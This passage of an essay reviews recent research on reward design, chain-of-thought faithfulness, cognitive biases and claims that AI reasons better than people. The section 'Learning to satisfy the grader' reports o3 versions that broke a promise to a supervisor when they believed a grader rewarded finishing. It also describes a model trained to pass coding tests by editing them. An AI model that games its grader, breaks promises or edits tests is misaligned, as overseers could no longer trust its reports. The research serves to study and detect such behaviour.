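A later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), starts from the problem with policy B. It argues that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, and that a reward for final answers is useless when the task is to prove a theorem. The team trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language and used its grades to train another model to write such proofs.

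The grading model, or verifier, gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. To train it, mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could earn the full reward even if the flaws it described didn't exist. Like policy B, it would have been right for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

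The model that writes proofs had a related fault. When it had to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The team made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the analysis)

A response in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, these are the highest rewards possible for some combinations:

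| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and the highest reward for repairing the flaw before it finishes. The reward formula nearly includes Taschek's idea that a reasoner who accepts the authority of logic can recognise its own mistakes.

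The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. For these results it wrote and revised many proofs of each problem and checked each proof up to 64 times. Human experts then graded the best proofs. Their grading is important because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so it could have repeated a mistake in every check, like Nunn's faulty computer.

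The verifier's standard differs slightly from validity. A valid proof can lose half its marks for leaving out details, and one with a subtle gap can get full marks if the verifier misses it. In the last two rounds of training, the team also replaced human labels with the combined verdicts of many automatic checks, which they report agreed well with expert judgment. A proof assistant would have removed the remaining doubt about the steps, but required formal versions of the problems and proofs.

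### Rewarding text that the answer depends on

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding models for correct final answers leads them to use the reasoning they write. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its chains of thought before and after training.

To measure causal importance, they cut off a chain of thought at each token and made the model answer immediately. If the model was already as likely to give its final answer after a few words as after the whole text, the score was near 0 because the rest of the text made no difference. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient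 and scored 1; otherwise it scored 0.

Outcome reward made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On some matrix puzzles, the chain of thought shrank to a vague plan while the answers improved. The researchers then trained another copy of the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, this copy was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the copy that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Outcome reward therefore seems to preserve the use of written reasoning mainly where that reasoning improves accuracy.

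Yu and colleagues found two remedies:

- They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had the model imitate explanations from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy improved too.
- They added either measure to the outcome reward. This generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The sufficiency gains remained when they deleted any restatement of the question from the text, so the model hadn't simply learned to copy it.

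Neither measure guarantees that reasoning is valid or faithful, because an answer can depend on steps that are invalid or that leave out part of what produced it. The remedies do make it harder for a model to write reasoning unrelated to its answer. However, the models had at most 7 billion weights, and results may differ for much larger ones.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) comes closer to rewarding validity itself. It compares step rewards, outcome rewards and mixtures of the two in small models. Training on step rewards alone gave the most correct answers on the full test set, 64% compared with 33% before training. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward gave the highest share of logically well-formed solutions, 60%. That share comes from only 45 questions, so small differences between mixtures mean little. The step reward also compared steps with a reference solution,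 so it might have under-rewarded valid solutions that took a different route.

### Predicting people before and after tuning

Preference training aims for answers that people approve of, which needn't match what they would do themselves. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured the difference with 120 pairs of models. Each pair was a base model and a version the same developer had trained further, typically on example answers and then on preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences.

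The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, two players bargained over a sum of money. In another, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. The researchers gave each model the history of the game and read off the probability it assigned to each possible choice. In each pair of models, the one whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. The researchers left out pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well.

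| Decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models also won clearly when both models received the same prompt format, so the format doesn't explain the result. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it either, because the tuned models won on one-shot games and lotteries, and in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. From the second round on, when players could respond to how the other side had treated them, the base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

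Shapira and colleagues explain this by what preference training does to a range of possible responses. In theory, the best policy under a common form of it is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose a base model gives retaliation a 60% chance and cooperation 40%, which is how people behave in some game. If raters' approval gives cooperation one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e² ≈ 7.4. Cooperation rises to about 83%, and the model no longer predicts the people who retaliate.

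The explanation is plausible, but the researchers use "normative" to mean both what raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters are unlikely to reward as fair. Yet the tuned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium in one-shot games, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for the base models. Approval of cooperation doesn't obviously account for that. Familiarity with textbook answers might explain it, as Shapira and colleagues mention.

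The study shows that the same training can bring a model closer to people on one task and further from them on another, as the results on formalist bias also suggested. It is about choices in games, so it doesn't show that tuned models reason more validly. All the models had public weights, and the people had played against language models, usually without knowing it.

Tuned models keep some unwanted human habits. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a puzzle that Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed a rule that was too specific and proposed triples that fitted their guess. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so those triples fitted it too and gave no sign that the guess was wrong.

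The eleven models in the study also tended to propose triples that fitted their guesses. Switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but not by making its method less biased. For each triple that fitted its guess, it proposed only 0.14 that conflicted with it, down from 0.50. Instructions that psychologists designed for people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised success across the models from 42% to 56% on average. The researchers then trained models on responses produced under those instructions, and the improvement carried over to a different discovery task. Looking for counterexamples was the better policy here because Wason's rule and most of those in the study were broad. Triples that fit a guess can still be useful tests when the guess is too broad, because they can refute it.

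### Learning to satisfy the grader

Whichever standard a reward enforces, a model could learn to follow that standard or to do whatever the grader rewards. The model's behaviour will look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

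They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish without it.

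| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader in both cases. An observer who saw only the 9% might have called it honest.

The team repeated the test with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing documents. The trend was weak on some sets of tasks.

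Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one question of style, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the version that cheated had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

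The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't measure. The team tried to address this, and showed that the method usually identifies the right loyalty in models whose loyalties are known.

Reading the chain of thought can't reliably replace such tests. In some runs, o3 wrote that it would break its promise because the grader would reward a finished task. But Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding about training episodes in which neither the prompt nor Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned grading. In about 5% of the episodes sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity still found signs that the model was aware of a grader.

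The study did not test whether models reason validly only when they expect a grader to check their reasoning. Researchers could adapt its method by teaching one copy of a model that the grader reads every step and another copy that the grader reads only the answer, then counting each copy's invalid steps on the same problems. If the model had learned to value valid reasoning for its own sake, both copies should make about the same number.

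## 2023 to 2026: claims that AI reasons better than people

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on research problems in theoretical physics. They concluded that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Other researchers compare models with people on cognitive biases, logic puzzles and economic games, and treat a higher score as a sign of greater rationality. These comparisons can support three different claims:

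| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system breaks a given norm less often than people | Both answer the same questions, and there is a reason to think the norm applies to them | Whether it follows other norms |
| Its beliefs and choices are more coherent | Both answer the same question in several equivalent forms | Whether the answers are right |
| It reaches more truths | Both face the same questions with comparable time and tools, and someone can check the answers without asking what people believe | How it reached them |

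The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the on-call engineer puts the chance that the server is down at 90% and the chance that it is up at 30%. Her beliefs are incoherent, because the two figures add up to 120%. If she pays 90p for a bet that returns £1 if the server is down and 30p for one that returns £1 if it is up, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever happens. A colleague who says 10% and 90% is perfectly coherent. But if the server is in fact down, the engineer is much closer to the truth. We can measure this by adding up the squared distances between each probability and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

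- Engineer: (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.10
- Colleague: (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.62

The engineer would have done slightly better with 80% and 20%. Those figures give an error of 0.08 if the server is down and 1.28 if it is up, compared with 0.10 and 1.30 for her own figures. Becoming coherent can therefore bring a reasoner closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Coherence doesn't make up for bad evidence, though, so a model could be more coherent than people and still be wrong more often.

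None of the three claims could be true if human behaviour defined what is correct. People as a group would score 100% by definition, and a model that was more coherent than people would lose marks wherever they are incoherent. A model could outscore individuals, but only by being more typical than they are. In the Linda experiment, 85% of students rated "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". If that were the correct answer, the average student would score 85%, and a model could score 100% by committing the conjunction fallacy every time. If reflective endorsement were the standard, a model could do better than people's first answers, but not better than the answers they would give after careful thought.

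### Tests of judgment

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic puzzles from psychology and found several human-like errors. Later that year Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that such errors had become much rarer in ChatGPT. Some of their questions came from the cognitive reflection test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would make the bat alone cost £1.10.

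These results supported the first claim for the models and puzzles of the time. But the bat and ball puzzle is famous, so a model could have learned the answer from its training text. Results were also less favorable to models under other norms. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human scores from earlier research, using questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and other advanced models of that period beat people on cognitive reflection and were less prone to most decision biases, but people did better on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning.

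Some of the scores in that benchmark are weak evidence of rationality because they are self-ratings. On questionnaires about decision-making, every model rated itself as more rational than people rate themselves. But the same models were no better than people at avoiding the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above others, so their self-ratings may be inflated.

Scoring the games requires choosing a norm, as scoring Wason's card task did. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and in versions with a known last round, Zhou and colleagues counted betrayal as rational because it is the equilibrium. In a version with no last round, they scored players by how close they came to the highest possible payoff, which rewards cooperation. Two copies of a model that always cooperated would get the lowest score by the first measure and the highest by the second. Most models scored below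 people on the equilibrium games, and nearly all scored above people on those that reward cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium games were too complex for the models and that the models' steady strategies helped them in the others, but a general inclination to cooperate would explain both results just as well.

### When a bias runs backwards

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether models become less biased when they think for longer, as one would expect if a chain of thought worked like careful human deliberation. The test used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases, seven models and 12,350 calls to them. Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant information, one of which also contained something meant to trigger the bias, such as an irrelevant number. Models answered by choosing a point on a scale,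 and each bias score was

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people.

| Human tendency | Average score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | Statistically reliable |
| Framing: choices change when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | −0.336 | Statistically reliable |
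| Loss aversion: losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Negative in all seven models, but varies widely between scenarios |
| Confirmation: people favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | Negative in all seven models, not reliable across scenarios |
| Escalation: people persist with a choice because they have committed to it | −0.070 | Negative in all seven models, not reliable across scenarios |
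| Availability: things that come easily to mind seem more common | −0.035 | Negative in six models, not reliable |

A negative score means that a model's bias runs opposite to people's, which does not in itself make it better. Suppose a manager can save 200 of 600 jobs for certain or gamble on saving them all. People tend to choose the certain option when they read that it saves 200 jobs, and to gamble when they read that it loses 400. A model with the reverse bias gambles more when it reads about jobs saved. Saving 200 of 600 jobs is the same as losing 400, so the wording should not change the choice in either direction. The norm therefore requires a score of zero, and −0.336, a shift of more than three points on an 11-point scale, violates it as badly as +0.336 would.

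For the same reason, a model can be biased even if its average shift is near zero. If half the scenarios raise its answers by 0.3 and the other half lower them by 0.3, the average shift is zero, although every pair of answers breaks the norm. Kraishan therefore also measured the size of each shift regardless of its direction.

Loss aversion may be an exception. Kraishan notes that an agent that cared only about average winnings would also score negatively on those choices. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters to such an agent, and the models' large negative score may show that they followed a norm. This is hard to tell with only five scenarios for each bias.

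Deliberation made no reliable difference. Shifts were 0.031 larger on average in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, which could easily be chance, and they did not reliably shrink as models thought for longer. However, the study covered only a narrow range of thinking lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens of thinking even when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. The models also date from 2025, so the study does not show whether the much longer thinking of late 2026 helps. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, just short of statistical significance.

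Kraishan's study tested models but no people. It used research on people only to decide which direction counted as positive. The study shows that models break a norm of consistency, but not whether they break it less than people do.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define bias as a systematic departure from computable answers, which avoids using people as the standard. But part of their benchmark measures coherence instead, counting a judgment as accurate if it matches the same model's answer without the bias trigger, even though that answer could be wrong. They also tested GPT-4o mini and two other models on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. The models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. An opinion's place in a list is no reason to hold it, so this preference is a fault even though the questions have no correct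 answer.

### The same rule in new words

Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use, without writing out any reasoning. For *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 of its responses in autumn 2026. Jev chose correctly all 500 times on a version of the Linda problem close to the original. When the researchers edited the problem without changing the rule that settles it, Jev was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

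Whether Jev outperforms the students in the Linda experiment therefore depends on the version used. It never erred on the original, where 85% of the students did, but it always erred on the edited one. Memorising the well-known problem would explain the difference, but Imperatrice and colleagues do not conclude that it did. Their results on 30 new scenarios fit a more general sensitivity to wording. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and on two others it went from never right to always right when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

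Asking a model one question 500 times shows how consistently it answers that question, but tests the rule in only one case. For the claim that a system follows a norm better than people do, 30 scenarios with 50 responses each would be much better evidence than one scenario with 1,500 responses. People also need to be tested on many scenarios, because their errors depend on the scenario too, as the different results for Linda and James showed.

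Changing the wording didn't always make Jev less accurate. It got nine cognitive reflection puzzles right every time, including three that the researchers had adapted. On a sentencing task, dice rolls also influenced Jev less than they had influenced legal professionals in an earlier experiment. The professionals gave a shoplifter an average of 5.28 months in prison after the dice totalled 3, and 7.81 months after they totalled 9. Jev's average rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months between the same totals, about an eighth of the human difference. This supports the first claim, but only for one bias and one case. The response formats may also have differed, and Jev's average still rose with the dice total, which was irrelevant to the sentence.

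Looking only at Jev's choices would also miss some incoherence. When the researchers reworded gains as losses, Jev still chose the safe option nearly every time, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by about 34 percentage points in the original problem and fell by about 11 in an edited one. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that this matters if software acts on the probabilities. A program might handle a customer's request automatically when Jev gives that option at least 80% and pass it to a person otherwise, so a drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person even if Jev's choice stayed the same.

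*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models answer questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

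Part of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get all four right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. People who occasionally lose concentration would also score lower under this rule, so a fair comparison has to apply it to both. Most of the models' wrong answers, 73%, were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Errors such as miscounting mugs are worth fixing, but they are weak evidence of whether a model draws valid conclusions from what it has correctly seen.

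Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a preliminary test. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the models look worse than they would on a random set of easy questions. Suppose two solvers each get 90% of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. On the 100 questions the first solver missed, it scores zero and the second scores about 90%, and these scores are reversed on the 100 the second missed. A list of open problems in mathematics has the opposite bias, because it contains only questions that people have failed to answer.

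### Proofs that nobody had found

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) noted in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its subscription for heavy users.

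About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof assistant Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A proof assistant catches sign errors that readers easily miss in a long argument.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had not said otherwise. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. The code for the other theorems, around 250, does state the main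 result. Xena also advises readers to test AI-written code before relying on it, since models may exploit loopholes and Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness.

The release is strong evidence for the third claim, in the sense that the model reached truths that people had not. The evidence doesn't depend on what mathematicians thought beforehand, because a proof is correct if its premises entail its conclusion. The results make no sense if human behaviour defines correctness, because nobody had solved these problems and so there was no human answer for the model to match. Chandra and colleagues list still bigger results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof, released that September, shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents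 had no formal training in mathematics.

The same release doesn't give a general rate at which the model outperforms mathematicians. The model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received. Mathematicians had solved none of those problems, but only because OpenAI had chosen unsolved ones. Three withdrawals among 722 papers is about 0.4%, and we would need a comparable figure for human papers to say who makes fewer mistakes. But choosing unsolved problems doesn't explain a solution to one like Navier–Stokes, which people had worked on for decades. If the errors of people and models were simply unrelated, we would expect each to solve some problems the other had missed, but people have had far more attempts at old and famous problems.

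### Physics problems with wrong answer keys

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The problems mostly extend known results. For instance, one takes a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. Every problem has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, usually a number. The agents received no hints:

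| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. At first the researchers thought it had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

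This provides an accidental comparison with people. The experts had chosen problems in their own fields and had time to solve them, yet several of their solutions were wrong, while Astra missed one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the experts had used AI tools, and they rechecked their solutions after an agent disagreed with them. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. They are unlikely to have reached the same wrong answer by chance, because the answers are so hard to guess, but both could have relied on the same faulty formula in the literature.

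The experts' considered agreement is good evidence that Astra was right, but it didn't make Astra right. The experts did have the last word in the grading, since Astra counted as right only after they agreed. But they changed their answers because they found errors in their calculations, and their solutions would still have been wrong if they had refused to look again.

Faulty answer keys can hide good reasoning on a much larger scale. If 10% of the answers in a physics test's key are wrong, a physicist who makes no mistakes will score about 90%, while a model that has learned the key-writers' mistakes along with their physics could score 100%. A test marked against that key can't show that anyone reasons better than the people who wrote it.

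Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six widely used sets of physics problems. On the three sets drawn from public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 answers that the original grading had marked wrong. They found that the question, the answer key or the grader was at fault in 148 cases, and the model in the other four. In one of the 148, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6), but an automatic grader scored it zero.

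On the three sets that experts had written, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed as follows:

| Problem set | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and other condensed matter) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

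The two columns of scores cover different sets of questions. Ansari and colleagues dropped the flawed questions they found in the first set and repaired those in the other two where they could. They also lacked the people to review 14 of the CritPt questions. Removing questions doesn't explain the whole increase. The model scored 82.6% on 56 of the original, unrepaired CritPt questions when graded against new answers that the physicists derived themselves.

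For four of the six sets, the physicists reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. They could therefore find right answers that graders had rejected, but not wrong answers that graders had accepted. Reviewing a random sample of accepted answers would help correct for this.

### Truth without understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the push to solve them as benchmarks harms mathematics.

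This objection is compatible with the claim about truth, but it implies that mathematicians want more from reasoning than true conclusions. Solving famous problems was a good proxy for understanding when people could do it only by developing new ideas that others could then learn and use. If a model can supply a proof without anyone developing such ideas, the number of solved problems becomes a worse measure of what mathematicians have learned. Wang had earlier faced a simpler version of this problem when his program could not identify which of its theorems were interesting.

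A defender of the AI results can reply that understanding often starts with a proof. Mathematicians can study it, simplify it and find out which of its ideas apply elsewhere, knowing that the statement is true. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. This reply is good if mathematicians have the time and incentive to do this work, which becomes less likely when hundreds of papers arrive in a day.

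Formal proofs don't remove the need for that work either. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They support large-scale translation of mathematics into formal language, but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. Somebody has to choose definitions that other people can build on, and a proof assistant accepts clumsy definitions as well as good ones.

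Physicists have a similar reason for not treating calculation as the whole of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late, after someone has built a theory, asked a useful question about it and turned that question into something computable. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are not good at this, and when asked to propose new problems, they focus on details that people find dull. The group can't quantify these impressions and notes that other physicists may have had different experiences.

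In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training methods help explain the gap. Developers can automatically reward right answers and accepted proofs at great scale, but nobody has an answer key for which question to ask next. Without one, progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to see, so some of the gap could come from how performance is measured.

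Using people as the standard is again a problem when judging taste in research problems. If an interesting problem is one that physicists find interesting, no agent could have better taste than physicists as a group, and an agent that proposed something they found dull would be wrong by definition. Physicists presumably mean more than this, because they sometimes admit that the field neglected a good problem for years. To allow for such mistakes, a test could record the problems that agents and physicists propose today and have the same teams work on both without knowing who proposed which. Researchers could later count how many of each group's problems led to results that others used.
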